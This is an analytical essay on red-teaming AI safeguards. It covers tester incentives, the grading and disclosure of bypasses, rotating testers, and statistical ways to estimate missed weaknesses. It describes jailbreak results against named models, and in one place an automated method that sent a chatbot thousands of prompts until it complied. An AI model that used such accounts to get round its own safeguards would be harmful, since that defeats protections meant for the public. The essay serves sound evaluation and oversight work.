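A red team's wish to please its client can make safeguards look better or worse, depending on what the client wants from the round. For example, a developer rebuilding its classifiers in March wants as many bypasses as possible, and a firm earns its next contract by finding them. In the week before launch, the same developer hopes the firm will find none. The firm's record from March is therefore weak evidence of how hard it will search just before launch, even though the people and skills are the same.

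Some firms also have reasons to exaggerate. One that sells protective software can gain by making a developer's own safeguards look poor, and one that charges for repairs can gain by finding a lot to repair. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, addresses incentives both to exaggerate and to understate problems. It says that organisations embedded in a developer shouldn't have other significant commercial business with AI companies of this kind, or accept any payment or other reward that depends on their findings.

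A developer that promised to renew a contract in return for a clean report would clearly break that last rule. But if a firm softens its reports only because it suspects that clean ones help it win renewals, there may be no promise to find. The firm might also be wrong, because its client may prefer tough testers, and then softening the reports wouldn't help it.

### How testers grade a bypass

Testers and developers can disagree widely, and in good faith, about how to grade a finding. Suppose an attack gets the model to provide three of the five steps in a dangerous procedure. The tester calls this serious. An engineer replies that the missing steps are the hard ones and that account monitoring would have caught the user anyway. The engineer may be right, and a tester who knows the system well can often see that faster than a newcomer. But a tester who has come to like and trust the engineer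 may also concede too easily.

Even a small amount of softening changes what an empty round shows. In the earlier example of 1,000 sets of safeguards, a team found 420 serious weaknesses and missed 180, so 31% of its 580 empty rounds hid a weakness. Now suppose that in one case out of ten, the team finds a serious bypass but ends up calling it moderate. That adds 42 rounds that look empty, and 222 of the 622 empty rounds now hide a weakness, or 36%. If the team softens one finding in five, the figure rises to 40%. As a formula, if r is the chance that the team reports a serious weakness as serious once it has found it, the detection probability d becomes d × r:

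chance that a weakness remains = p(1 − dr) / (1 − pdr)

Using more teams doesn't necessarily fix this. If two firms find the same bypass and each has an independent 10% chance of downgrading it, there is only a 1% chance that both will. But if they downgrade it for the same reason, such as hearing the same argument from the same engineer or wanting the same contract, that chance could be close to 10%. Firms can therefore make the same grading error even if their techniques are completely different. Someone who doesn't work for the developer or depend on it for contracts could regrade a sample of the bypasses, ideally without knowing which team submitted them or how the team had rated them.

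Testers may also feel pressure to give a definite verdict when they didn't have enough access to reach one. *Key Institutional Considerations* recommends that regulators let evaluators report insufficient evidence as a valid finding, so that a company can't secure a pass by withholding information. For a red team, this would mean reporting a round as inconclusive if the test accounts failed halfway through. A new firm that wants to look competent may hesitate to report this, as may a returning team whose friends at the company are trying to meet a launch date.

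### What the public gets to read

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers all its outside assessors compensation through direct payment, credits for using its models, or both, though some decline. It says that no payment depends on the results. Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

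The company includes excerpts from its contracts. One lets assessors use their work in non-commercial research and publications if they disclose no confidential information and OpenAI approves the text in writing first. Confidential information includes the assessors' own work product and the terms of the contract. Another excerpt lifts some of the restrictions after two years, except for trade secrets, and makes an exception for academic work based on a version OpenAI has released publicly.

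These excerpts come from agreements about pre-release assessments. OpenAI says such assessments differ from red teaming, which stress tests safeguards in detail, and its contracts with red teams may be looser or stricter. If they use similar wording, a red team could find it easier to publish results on a repaired model than on the version it broke, because the agreements treat unreleased versions and snapshots of a model as non-public. For example, if a red team broke a prototype in May and OpenAI released only a repaired version in July, the team would still need permission to publish its results from the prototype, while results from the July version might fall under an exception.

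OpenAI disclosed that UK AISI repeatedly jailbroke GPT-5.6, so it doesn't always use its control to hide failures. But it decided how much detail to include, and it was much vaguer about what the private firms found.

A developer's review of a report for factual accuracy can also turn into an argument about its conclusions. An assessor might write that a criminal could have carried out the attack, and the developer might reply that this is inaccurate because the criminal would have lost the account. Both claims are predictions, not facts that someone can look up. If the report has to come out before launch and the assessor hopes to test the next model, the assessor may easily soften "could have" to "might in some circumstances have".

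Even when outsiders are free to reach their own conclusions, others may not be able to check them. In November 2026 METR published an assessment of how fast Anthropic's AI development was speeding up. METR had about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with staff. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that METR had complete independence to form its own conclusions. He also said that Anthropic had redacted a lot because the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. NDTV reports that the redactions limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates.

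This wasn't a test of safeguards, and the redactions are not evidence that METR changed its view. Red teams that test safeguards need even more secrecy, because a full account of a working jailbreak would help criminals. So readers often can't tell whether a developer removed a passage for safety, for business reasons or out of embarrassment.

SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, has published rules for how developers may review its reports. Developers see the reports in advance and can point out confidential business information for SecureBio to redact, but they may not remove results to hide a model's performance or an unfavourable finding. SecureBio also states whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions. This is especially helpful because readers then know whether they are missing a detail or part of the argument.

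SecureBio's rules could conflict with OpenAI's contract excerpts. If OpenAI considers a result confidential and SecureBio considers it an unfavourable finding that the public should see, it isn't clear whose view would prevail, because their contract isn't public. SecureBio says it has released reports independently of developers, including one on GPT-5.5, so the arrangement has worked at least some of the time.

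### Time together, and who chooses and pays

The developer usually decides which testers return, and that decision alone can cause returning testers to report fewer serious bypasses than new ones, even if the length of the relationship has no effect.

The share of borderline bypasses that testers call serious can fall between rounds without any firm changing its standards, if the developer invites back only the more lenient firms. For example, ten firms might take part in the first round, with five strict firms calling 60% of borderline bypasses serious and five lenient firms calling 40% serious, for an average of 50%. If the developer then invites back only the five lenient firms, perhaps just because they were quicker and argued less, the second-round average is 40%. This drop would look as though the firms had become softer as they got to know the developer.

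The debate about financial auditors often mixes these questions too. Some countries require companies to change their audit partner or audit firm after a set number of years. Supporters hope a newcomer will be less attached to the client, while opponents answer that a newcomer doesn't understand the business yet and may miss more in the first years. Both could be right about the effect of time. But a company that has to change its auditor normally still helps choose the next one and pays the fee, so the rule does little to reduce the self-interest threat.

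A good study of red teams would vary the two things separately. Researchers could plant the same serious weakness in several test systems and record how often teams report it. Some teams would be new to the developer and others would be in their third round. For half of each group, the developer would choose and pay the teams throughout. For the other half, an outside body would assign them at random and pay a fixed fee. The results might look like this, with invented figures:

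| Share of teams that report the weakness | Developer chooses and pays | Outside body assigns and pays |
|---|---|---|
| First round with this developer | 60% | 70% |
| Third round with this developer | 45% | 66% |

Here, returning teams do 15 points worse than new ones when the developer selects and pays the teams, but only 4 points worse when it doesn't. Most of the problem would therefore come from selection and payment, and the developer could keep much of the benefit of experience by giving up control over who returns. If the gap were 15 points in both columns, the more likely causes would be familiarity or a lack of new ideas, and changing who pays wouldn't help much.

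The researchers would also need the logs of what each team tried. If a team triggered the weakness but left it out of the report, the problem is in the reporting. If the team never tried anything close to the weakness, it may have run out of ideas or avoided an unwelcome subject, and the logs alone wouldn't show which.

Several proposals try to separate paying for an evaluation from choosing the evaluator. *Key Institutional Considerations* recommends requiring companies to fund evaluations but not letting them choose the evaluator. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* would have frontier AI companies pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum bringing together the founding members and providing the first money. A testing firm would then depend less on the goodwill of any one developer. But the Forum is an association of the developers,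 so they might still collectively influence which testers get work.

Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California has passed laws to set standards for independent verification organisations and create a registry of evaluators. Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan pointed out that evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they evaluate, which can create a conflict of interest. A registry might make it easier to find a different evaluator, but it doesn't by itself determine who chooses the evaluator.

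The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims for AI still rely entirely on evaluations that companies produce themselves or on vendors they select. This fairly describes the private red-teaming firms but is too strong overall, because UK AISI is a government body that OpenAI doesn't hire as a vendor. Having an outside body assign the private firms would be harder than having one assign accountants, since the developer would have to trust strangers with unreleased models and details of its safeguards. The outside body could address this by vetting a pool of firms in advance and drawing one for each round. Some would still be returning testers, but the developer wouldn't have picked them for being easy to work with.

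### Limits on coming back

The published terms of OpenAI, the Frontier Model Forum and SecureBio don't limit how often the same outsiders may test the same developer's models. OpenAI recommends sustained relationships and says it wants a diverse group of organisations that can evaluate its models regularly. The Forum asks for independent judgment and sustainable funding, but it describes its members' practices and doesn't set binding standards. SecureBio refuses funding that depends on results and discloses whether it received funding, but these rules are the same however many assessments it has done for a developer.

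SecureBio keeps some of its test questions completely private and regularly checks whether models perform differently on those than on the rest, a practice that becomes more valuable with each round. It also reports only summary figures, so that developers can't work on particular questions, and forbids them to train on any part of its tests. These measures help keep a returning evaluator's tests from becoming too familiar to the developer, but they don't address the evaluator's own growing familiarity with the developer.

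SecureBio's rules build on AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group that SecureBio belongs to. Adan and colleagues summarise the standard's main conditions as enough technical access, computing power and time, and autonomy over the scope, methods and presentation of results. The standard also has rules on conflicts of interest. SecureBio doesn't mention any limit on repeat engagements in its account of the standard.

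Bak-Coleman (2026) sharply criticizes the conflict rules in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. One item on the AEF-1 checklist is whether any staff working on the evaluation work for the developer or a direct competitor at the same time. Bak-Coleman objects that an evaluator who left the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. He contrasts this with the journal *PNAS*, which treats competing interests as relevant if they occurred in the 48 months before submission.

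Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 can't deal with the influence of future access on current evaluations. In his invented example, an evaluator worries that an unfavourable report will mean no further invitations, and he says no specific question on the checklist would reveal this. The gap is real but hard to close with a checklist, because nearly every evaluator hopes to work again and would have to answer yes to a question about it. Factual questions would be more informative, such as how many rounds the evaluator has done for the developer and how much of the evaluator's income or access comes from that developer.

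Bak-Coleman criticises what the rules permit, but a permitted conflict doesn't prove a biased result. The standard also addresses some of the five threats directly. It bars the developer from having organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and it requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts clearly. A broad reading of the disclosure requirement would cover a long relationship, but a narrow one would let an evaluator in its eighth round with the same developer leave it out.

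*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which is about evaluators who work inside a developer, suggests that rotating evaluators can reduce familiarity bias and the risk that an evaluator becomes captured over repeated engagements, while disclosure makes other sources of bias easier to see and manage. It recommends both as possible terms in the contract between the evaluator and the developer, so the developer would have to agree to them. Unless the contract also let someone else choose the replacement, the developer could follow the rotation rule and still pick the most agreeable firm each time.

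## How to tell better safeguards from exhausted testers

Replacing a red team is expensive because newcomers have to learn the system, so a developer needs to know whether the old team still searches well. The number of bypasses it reports is a poor guide. Suppose a team reports twelve bypasses in March and three in September. The safeguards may have become stronger, or the testers may have run out of ideas, put in fewer hours or covered a smaller part of the system. The developer may also have adopted a stricter definition of a serious bypass. Several of these may have happened at once.

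### From ten minutes to seven hours

The same doubt applies to the 40-fold difference in jailbreaking effort that AISI reported between two systems. Expert red-teamers needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the older system. They needed more than seven hours on the newer one, released six months later, and had to develop a new universal jailbreak. Both attacks targeted biological misuse and worked about equally well.

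The hours a team needs to find a bypass are a better measure than the number of bypasses it finds because they account for effort, but a team that is running out of ideas would also take longer. Xander Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his red team's work at AISI, calls time a "pretty rough metric". On one model, his team needed about five hours to find a jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful categories. Exhausted testers should have been slow at both. Among the latest models from different developers, some took the team about 30 minutes and others about five hours.

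Davies attributes these gaps to targeted investment by the companies, for example in separate classifiers. More capable models don't seem to be much harder to attack in general. In data from a public attack competition, AISI found that capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness.

Another possible reason the team was slow only on biology is that the biological safeguards had come to fit its own attacks. OpenAI and Anthropic had repaired those safeguards in response to AISI's jailbreaks. AISI doesn't name the two systems in its comparison, so outsiders can't check whether it had helped to strengthen the one that took longer to break. An equally skilled new team might have needed as little as two hours or as many as twenty.

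Experience skews the comparison in the opposite direction from exhaustion. Davies says that whenever defenders made progress, his team came up with more sophisticated attacks. If the team was better by the second test, the rise from 10 minutes to seven hours understates how much harder the second system was to break.

Luck probably isn't the main explanation. If both systems were equally hard to break and the team had the same small chance of success in every minute, one test would still take at least 40 times as long as the other about 5% of the time, and at least five times as long a third of the time. Real attacks build on earlier attempts, so the times probably vary less. Still, a developer that sees the time rise from two hours to six shouldn't conclude much from one test of each version.

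The British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes the result as a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations". AISI words it more carefully and doesn't specify whether the same company made both systems. If different companies made them, part of the difference may be unrelated to time, since Davies found a tenfold gap between models that were all recent.

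The 2026 figures don't simply extend the trend, because they are for hacking jailbreaks rather than biology ones. AISI needed six hours for GPT-5.5, and OpenAI says that AISI often needed only hours for GPT-5.6. If hacking was among the categories that took ten minutes before, six hours is a big improvement.

Experts also need fewer hours as software takes over more of the work, even if the safeguards stay the same. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes how the team used a custom algorithm on a chatbot that had refused its requests, sending it thousands of automated prompts until it complied. A log that lists expert hours, computing time and the number of prompts separately would at least reveal a shift from expert work to software.

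### What a team's own record can show

A developer should start by making the rounds comparable. It can divide the number of findings by the hours spent attacking, leaving out setup and report writing, and include only the parts of the system that the team tested both times. If the standard for a serious bypass has changed, someone can regrade the old findings by the new one. OpenAI says it is working with industry partners on a common rating system for jailbreaks, which would make this easier.

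The next thing to look at is how many findings are new. The novelty rate is the share of a round's findings that belong to attack classes not seen in earlier rounds. It can mislead on its own, as these invented figures for one team show:

| Round | Hours | Bypasses | Bypasses in new classes | Novelty rate | Bypasses in new classes per 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 20 | 8 | 40% | 4 |
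| 3 | 200 | 10 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 4 | 100 | 4 | 3 | 75% | 3 |

This team still has ideas, and the safeguards have improved against its old ones. From round 2 to round 4, bypasses in old classes fell from six per 100 hours to one, presumably because the repairs worked, while bypasses in new classes fell only from four per 100 hours to three. The total fell from 20 to 4 partly because the team worked half as many hours in round 4. Someone who saw only that total might suspect that the team was finished, and someone who saw only the novelty rate would think it was becoming more inventive.

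If all four bypasses in round 4 had been variations on old attacks, the figures would be much harder to interpret. The team might have run out of ideas, or there might be few new weaknesses left for anyone to find. If a team keeps finding new classes of attack, that is therefore good evidence that it isn't exhausted, but if it stops finding them, no one can tell why from its findings alone.

All of this depends on who decides whether a bypass counts as new. An engineer who fixed the weakness behind one class of attack would prefer that a later bypass exploit a different weakness, because that would mean the fix has held. A tester who gets a bonus for novelty also wants every bypass to count as new. A manager who has to announce a launch date may prefer to call a bypass a minor variation of an earlier one.

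Someone who classifies a bypass without knowing which round it came from can't favour any of these answers. The developer can shuffle the bypasses from all rounds and remove names, dates and version numbers. Two people then separately sort them into attack classes, using rules written in advance, and settle their disagreements before learning which round each bypass came from. They need to see which part of the safeguards failed as well as the text of the attack, because two attacks that look very different may exploit the same weakness.

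### Estimating the chance that the next finding is new

A simple formula can estimate how close a team is to repeating itself. Alan Turing devised it during his wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good later developed and published it:

chance that the next finding belongs to a new class ≈ number of classes seen exactly once / number of findings

Suppose a team has 20 findings on one version of the safeguards, and three attack classes appear only once among them. The estimate is 3/20, or 0.15, because a finding picked at random has a 3 in 20 chance of being the only one in its class. Such a finding would have looked new to someone who had only the other 19.

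If the team finds a bypass every ten hours, and each bypass has a 0.15 chance of belonging to a new class, finding the next new class will take about 67 hours of work on average. A developer can compare that time with the cost of bringing in someone else, even if it doesn't know why new classes have become rare.

With only 20 findings, a single coding decision can change the estimate a lot. The estimate falls to 0.10 if a coder moves one of the three single findings into a larger class, and rises to 0.25 if the coder splits a class of two findings into two classes. The developer also shouldn't pool findings from before and after a repair, because the repair changes how often each class turns up.

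The formula also assumes that the team keeps searching in the same way. If all 20 findings came from conversations in English, the 0.15 applies only to more English conversations with the same testers, and can't be used to predict what a team working in other languages would find. A team could bring the estimate down to zero and still miss most of the system's weaknesses.

### What to measure when a team finds nothing

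None of this works for a round with no findings, but the team's failed attempts are still informative. Suppose its March log has 400 attempts, including 48 approaches that it tried exactly once. By the same formula, the next attempt had about a 12% chance of using an approach that was new for the round. If the September log also has 400 attempts but only four approaches tried exactly once, the chance was 1%, and the team was mostly repeating itself.

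A round with no successful attacks is better evidence for the safeguards if the team tried a wide range of attacks than if it repeated the same three approaches. OpenAI asked Astra's testers to submit whole attack trajectories, and logs that also included the failed ones would be enough for this comparison.

A log with few approaches isn't always a bad sign, because the testers may have found a promising one early and spent the rest of the week improving it. Testers can also easily fake variety by trying dozens of hopeless approaches if they know the developer is counting. Someone who understands the attacks should therefore read a sample of the log and judge whether each approach had a serious chance of working.

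### Comparing the findings of two teams

A team's record doesn't show what the team never thought to try. To estimate how many weaknesses it missed, the developer can ask a fresh team to attack the same version and count how many weaknesses both teams find. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way. They catch some, mark them, put them back and see how many in the next catch have marks.

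Suppose the returning team finds 12 weaknesses and the fresh team finds ten, of which four are on both lists. The fresh team found four of the 12 known weaknesses, or a third. If its ten findings are also a third of all the weaknesses, there are 30 in total. This simple estimate tends to be too high when the numbers are small, so statisticians often use a version by Douglas Chapman:

estimated total = (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

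Here n1 and n2 are the numbers of weaknesses each team found, and m is the number that both found. The result is 13 × 11 / 5 − 1 = 27.6, or about 28. Together the teams found 12 + 10 − 4 = 18 weaknesses, so about ten remain unknown.

This estimate is very rough. One more shared finding would lower it to about 23, and one fewer would raise it to about 35. The usual 95% interval runs from the 18 known weaknesses to about 41. Still, a developer that had heard only from the returning team would have known of 12 weaknesses and might have thought the list nearly complete.

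The estimate is also likely to be too low, because some weaknesses are easy for every team to find. Suppose a system has 40 weaknesses, and each team has an 80% chance of finding each of the ten easy ones and a 10% chance of finding each of the 30 hard ones. On average, each team finds 11 weaknesses, including about 6.7 that the other team also finds. Chapman's formula then gives a total of about 18. Together the teams have found about 15, so the developer would conclude that only two or three remain, when the true number is about 25. Nearly all the overlap comes from the easy weaknesses, so the formula greatly overestimates the share of all weaknesses that each team found.

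The estimate can be too high if the teams divide the work. Giving new testers a list of known vulnerabilities, for example, saves them time but removes most of the overlap. If the fresh team avoided everything on the list, m would be zero, and the formula would give a total of 142. The overlap is also lost if the developer repairs the first team's findings before the second team starts. For the comparison to work, both teams need to test the same unrepaired version, with the same scope and no knowledge of each other's results.

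The number of weaknesses is also a poor measure of danger, because ten unknown weaknesses might all be minor, or one of them might give access to everything the safeguards protect.

### Planting weaknesses on purpose

The most direct way to measure a team's detection probability is to hide weaknesses in a private copy of the system and count how many the team finds. If it finds four of ten, the estimate of d is 0.4. The uncertainty is large with so few seeded weaknesses, and the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 0.17 to 0.69. If someone starts with a 60% belief that a real weakness exists and this team finds nothing in a round, that belief would fall to 47%, or to between about 32% and 55% across the interval.

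If the team found 16 of 40 seeded weaknesses, the estimate would still be 0.4, but the interval would narrow to 0.26–0.55. Few developers will want to seed 40 weaknesses for one round. They could combine the results of several rounds, but this works only if the team's ability stays about the same, which is what is in doubt. A team that finds seven of ten seeded weaknesses in its first round and four of ten in its fourth may be getting worse, but a drop of that size could easily be luck.

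The seeded weaknesses also help to estimate how many real ones there are. If the team finds four of ten seeded weaknesses and six real ones, and both kinds are equally hard to find, there are about 6 / 0.4 = 15 real weaknesses, including about nine not yet found. The interval for d gives a range of about nine to about 35 real weaknesses in total.

But engineers who plant weaknesses often make them too easy to find, because they choose kinds of flaw they already know about. That makes d look too high. The developer can get realistic flaws by undoing old repairs, which brings back weaknesses the product once had. These would have to be repairs that this team knows nothing about, because returning testers will try their own earlier attacks first and would need only minutes to find a weakness they had reported themselves.

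Seeded weaknesses can also spoil a round. A team that gets in through one may stop looking for real ones, so the developer should block each seeded weakness once the team has reported it and ask the team to continue. The developer should also tell testers beforehand that some weaknesses may be artificial. Testers who discover this by accident may feel tricked, and a few might start looking for signs of tampering instead of ways past the safeguards.

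### Using attack software as a fixed standard

A program can run the same attacks on every system without getting bored or running out of time. The AI security nonprofit FAR.AI reported a comparison of this kind in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (July 2026). It collected more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques, then ran 1,000 random combinations and 500 expert-guided combinations against each of four models. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

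FAR.AI found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Tester fatigue can't explain the difference, because every model faced the same search. If a developer ran a fixed set of techniques like this on each new version, it could tell whether its safeguards were improving against these techniques, regardless of changes in its human testers.

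The result for GPT-5.6 doesn't contradict UK AISI's repeated success against it, because UK AISI could see far more of the safeguards and OpenAI had worked to mitigate the jailbreaks UK AISI found by the launch. FAR.AI describes its standard as a floor, since it covers only public techniques. A score of zero means a model withstands these attacks, but a skilled team may still bypass its safeguards in an afternoon.

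The expert-guided combinations also suggest that software can't fully replace people. They accounted for 385 of the 448 universal jailbreaks found for Grok and 231 of the 249 for Gemini, with half as many attempts as the random search. Who combines the techniques matters a lot, even when the techniques are the same. A fixed set of techniques also becomes less useful once developers start training against it, as old jailbreaks do.

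### Testing old and new versions with both kinds of testers

A developer that wants to know whether its safeguards or its testers have changed can have returning and fresh testers attack both the old version and the new one. These invented figures are bypasses per 100 hours:

| | Old version | New version | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returning testers | 8 | 2 | 75% |
| Fresh testers | 8 | 6 | 25% |

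If the developer had only the first row, it would report that its safeguards had become four times as hard to bypass. The second row suggests that the safeguards have improved by about a quarter against a newcomer. Much of the decline in the returning testers' results is therefore specific to those testers.

If the fresh testers' rate had also fallen from eight to two, the developer could be fairly confident that the improvement was general. If it had stayed at eight, the new version would be better only against people who had already attacked the old one. If it had fallen further than the returning testers' rate, say to one, the returning testers' knowledge of the system would be helping them against the stronger safeguards, and replacing them would be a mistake.

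The comparison doesn't show whether the returning testers have run out of ideas or the safeguards have come to fit their attacks. To find out, the developer could have them test a comparable product whose safeguards it has never repaired using their reports. If they find eight bypasses per 100 hours there, they are still good testers, and the developer should make its repairs broader. If they find only two while fresh testers find eight, the returning testers have more likely run out of ideas. In both cases the developer needs fresh testers to measure its progress, but dismissing the returning team would be a waste.

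Small samples can make this comparison unreliable. Suppose each figure in the table comes from 100 hours of testing. If returning and fresh testers were equally likely to find bypasses in the new version, a gap at least as large as two bypasses against six would still arise by chance about 29% of the time. With 400 hours per figure and the same rates, the counts would be eight and 24, and the probability would fall below 1%, but the four figures would take 1,600 hours of testing in total.

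Even these probabilities are too optimistic because they treat each bypass as a separate discovery, but a tester who finds one good approach may submit five bypasses in an afternoon. Counting attack classes instead of bypasses would help, and so would having many testers in each group, so that one talented person can't decide the result.

Differences in skill can also distort the comparison, because each version needs its own group of fresh testers. If the group testing the new version happens to be more skilled, the safeguards will seem to have improved less than they did. The developer can reduce this risk by recruiting all the fresh testers at once and assigning them to the two versions at random.

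Returning testers' results are harder to compare between rounds because the developer chose which teams to invite back, often for their good results. If ten equally skilled teams each find an average of five bypasses per 100 hours, the luckiest will typically have found about nine after 100 hours. If the developer invites only that team back, it will probably find about five in the next round, even if the safeguards are no better and the testers are just as keen. To avoid mistaking this drop for exhaustion or progress, the developer could decide which teams to invite back before it sees their results.

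Testers also need the same access in every part of the comparison. OpenAI described its private testers' access to GPT-5.6's safeguards as unprecedented, so the testers may have found more bypasses than in earlier rounds just because they could see more. Giving testers more access with each new version can hide both an improvement in the safeguards and a decline in the testers' performance.

The public evidence for Astra would fill very little of such a table. OpenAI cites external testing as one reason for calling Astra more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it doesn't say how many bypasses outside teams found on GPT-5.6, how many hours they spent on either model, or how fresh testers did. The claim may well be true, since Astra also did much better against attack software, but the outside teams' results can't show how much of the change came from the safeguards.

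### Checking what outsiders find after release

After release, people with no connection to the developer or its testers can attack the safeguards. The bypasses they find come too late to inform the release decision, but they can help the developer check the testers' work and choose the next team. OpenAI says it continues red teaming after deployment and has a round-the-clock programme to investigate and fix new findings, so it could collect this information as part of its normal work.

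When an outsider reports a serious bypass, the developer can replay it on an archived copy of the version the red team tested. If it works there, the red team missed it. If it doesn't, a later change may have introduced the weakness. The archive has to include the classifiers and their settings as well as the model, because a bypass may depend on any of them.

Suppose a team found six serious weaknesses before release, and outsiders later report four more that existed at the time. The team found six of the ten known weaknesses, so its detection probability was probably no higher than about 0.6, and it may well have been lower if others remain unreported. If the four missed weaknesses were all in parts of the system that the team had barely tested, the developer also knows what kind of tester to look for next.

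It is unfair to blame a team for missing a weakness in image uploads if the developer asked it to test only text. Several simple bypasses in the first week of public use are probably a sign of a bad team, but a single one after months is not, because outsiders may by then have had thousands of times as many hours as the red team.

A few months without a reported bypass is much weaker evidence. Criminals who find one have good reason to keep it secret, and skilled outsiders may be busy with another product that offers a larger bounty. The developer should at least know how many people were trying before it takes the lack of reports as a sign that its testers did well.

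### Warning signs and how to investigate them

| Warning sign | Explanation other than exhausted testers | Test that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| The team reports fewer bypasses | It had fewer hours, a smaller scope or a higher bar for serious bypasses | Regrade old findings by the new standard and compare rates per hour for the parts tested both times |
| Bypasses per hour fall sharply | The safeguards are stronger against everyone, or only against this team's attacks | Have returning and fresh testers attack the old and new versions |
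| Every finding is a variation on an old attack | Few other weaknesses remain | Have a fresh team attack the same version, and ask coders who don't know the source to compare the findings |
| The team keeps trying the same few approaches | It is improving one promising attack | Read the log, then plant weaknesses that call for a different approach |
| The first jailbreak takes much longer to find | The safeguards are stronger, the tools have changed or the team was unlucky | Time the same team on less protected categories, and repeat the test with fresh testers |
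| A team does worse after the developer invites it back for its good results | It was lucky in the first round | Compare it with teams that the developer chose before seeing any results |
| Outsiders find simple bypasses soon after an empty round | A later change introduced the weaknesses, or they were outside the round's scope | Replay the bypasses on the archived version and check them against the instructions for the round |

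## Ways to change the testers between rounds

The best way to change testers depends on what has gone wrong. New people help if the old team has run out of techniques. If the safeguards work mainly against the old team's attacks, new people won't fix that, but they will show how bad the problem is. If the testers are lenient because they want the next contract, their replacements may be just as lenient, so the developer has to change who chooses and pays the testers.

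### Keeping the team, or most of it

Keeping the whole team is cheapest and best for checking repairs, but by itself it solves none of these problems. The developer can add a little variety by giving the testers different work. Suppose three testers have spent two rounds on text conversations, while two others attacked the tools that an AI agent uses. If they swap for the third round, each part of the system gets testers who haven't searched it before. Swapping doesn't help find weaknesses that no one on the team would think of.

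A bigger change is to replace one or two testers in each round. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 537/2014* (2014) requires something similar of firms that audit banks, insurers and listed companies. They must rotate their most senior audit staff gradually, as individuals rather than as a whole team. If a red team of five replaces one of its original members after each round, two of the original members remain in round 4. The developer pays for one newcomer's setup time per round and always has someone who remembers the earlier repairs.

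With partial replacement, a newcomer joins four people who already have tools and favourite attacks, and may be using both within a week. A newcomer from the same firm may have been using them for years. The developer can delay the team's influence by having newcomers attack alone for the first week and hand in their logs before meeting the others. Partial replacement also leaves the incentives unchanged, because the same firm keeps the contract.

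### Replacing everyone

A completely new team brings new techniques, and the developer hasn't trained its safeguards on that team's attacks. But everyone has to learn the system at once. If each newcomer needs three working days for this, as in the earlier example, five testers with 80 hours each spend 120 of their 400 hours learning before they start attacking. Ten testers with 40 hours each would spend 240. A developer that wants newcomers should therefore hire fewer people for longer.

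Accountants have argued about the same trade-off for decades. After the Enron and WorldCom scandals, the US Congress considered making companies change audit firms regularly and asked its investigative agency, the GAO, to study the idea. GAO's *Public Accounting Firms* (2003) surveyed audit firms and large companies. About 79% of the larger audit firms and the Fortune 1000 companies thought a change of firm makes an audit failure more likely in the early years, because the new auditor doesn't know the company yet. Nearly all the larger audit firms expected the first year to cost over 20% more than later years. Including the companies' own expenses, GAO estimated the extra first-year cost at 43% to 128% of the usual annual fee, but called this calculation only illustrative. It concluded that mandatory changes might not be the most efficient way to make auditors more independent.

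These figures are the opinions of people with a stake in the answer. The average Fortune 1000 company had kept its auditor for about 22 years, and neither side wanted the bother of changing. One result is still worrying because it concerns what the audit firms themselves would do. About 59% of them said they would probably move their most knowledgeable staff to other clients as their term neared its end, and they accepted that this would increase the risk of a failed audit.

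A red-teaming firm that knows round 4 is its last has a reason to send its best people elsewhere, and that round may be the one before launch. The developer can prevent this by naming the individual testers in the contract. It could also keep the end date secret, but then the firm would keep hoping for a renewal, which rotation is partly meant to prevent.

### Adding a second team or a bounty

The developer can keep the returning team and have a fresh team attack the same version at the same time. This is the best design for finding out what the returning team misses, because the developer can compare the two teams' findings. The developer also doesn't have to decide in advance whether the returning team has got worse.

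EU audit law encourages companies to use more than one auditor at a time. An audit firm must normally leave a client after ten years, but member states may extend the limit to 24 years if the company has more than one firm working at the same time after the first ten. The legislators reasoned that a second auditor reinforces professional scepticism. The firms must also produce a joint report, which red teams shouldn't copy. Two teams that have to agree on a report will see each other's work, and the overlap between their findings then can't be used to estimate what both missed.

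If a returning team and a new team split a fixed budget, each gets only half the hours, and the new team spends some of its hours on setup. This design fails if both teams use the same attack software, or if each leaves the tedious parts of the system to the other.

An open bounty reaches the widest range of people, including some the developer would never have thought to hire. It also pays them for finding flaws. But the cost is hard to predict. A developer that offers $20,000 for each universal jailbreak may pay nothing or $200,000, and its staff may have to read hundreds of worthless reports either way. The developer also can't show an unreleased prototype or the details of its classifiers to everyone who signs up. A bounty therefore suits a nearly finished product better than an early one.

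Former contractors can also enter a bounty, so the developer should ask each successful participant whether they took part in earlier testing before counting a bypass as a newcomer's work.

### Letting someone else choose

If an outside body assigns the testers, they no longer need to please the developer to get the next job. This is the only design here that directly addresses incentives. It does little to widen the range of techniques testers use unless the outside body also rotates the teams it sends. It also causes delays and requires security checks on people the developer didn't pick, as well as a budget for the assigning body that the developer can't cut.

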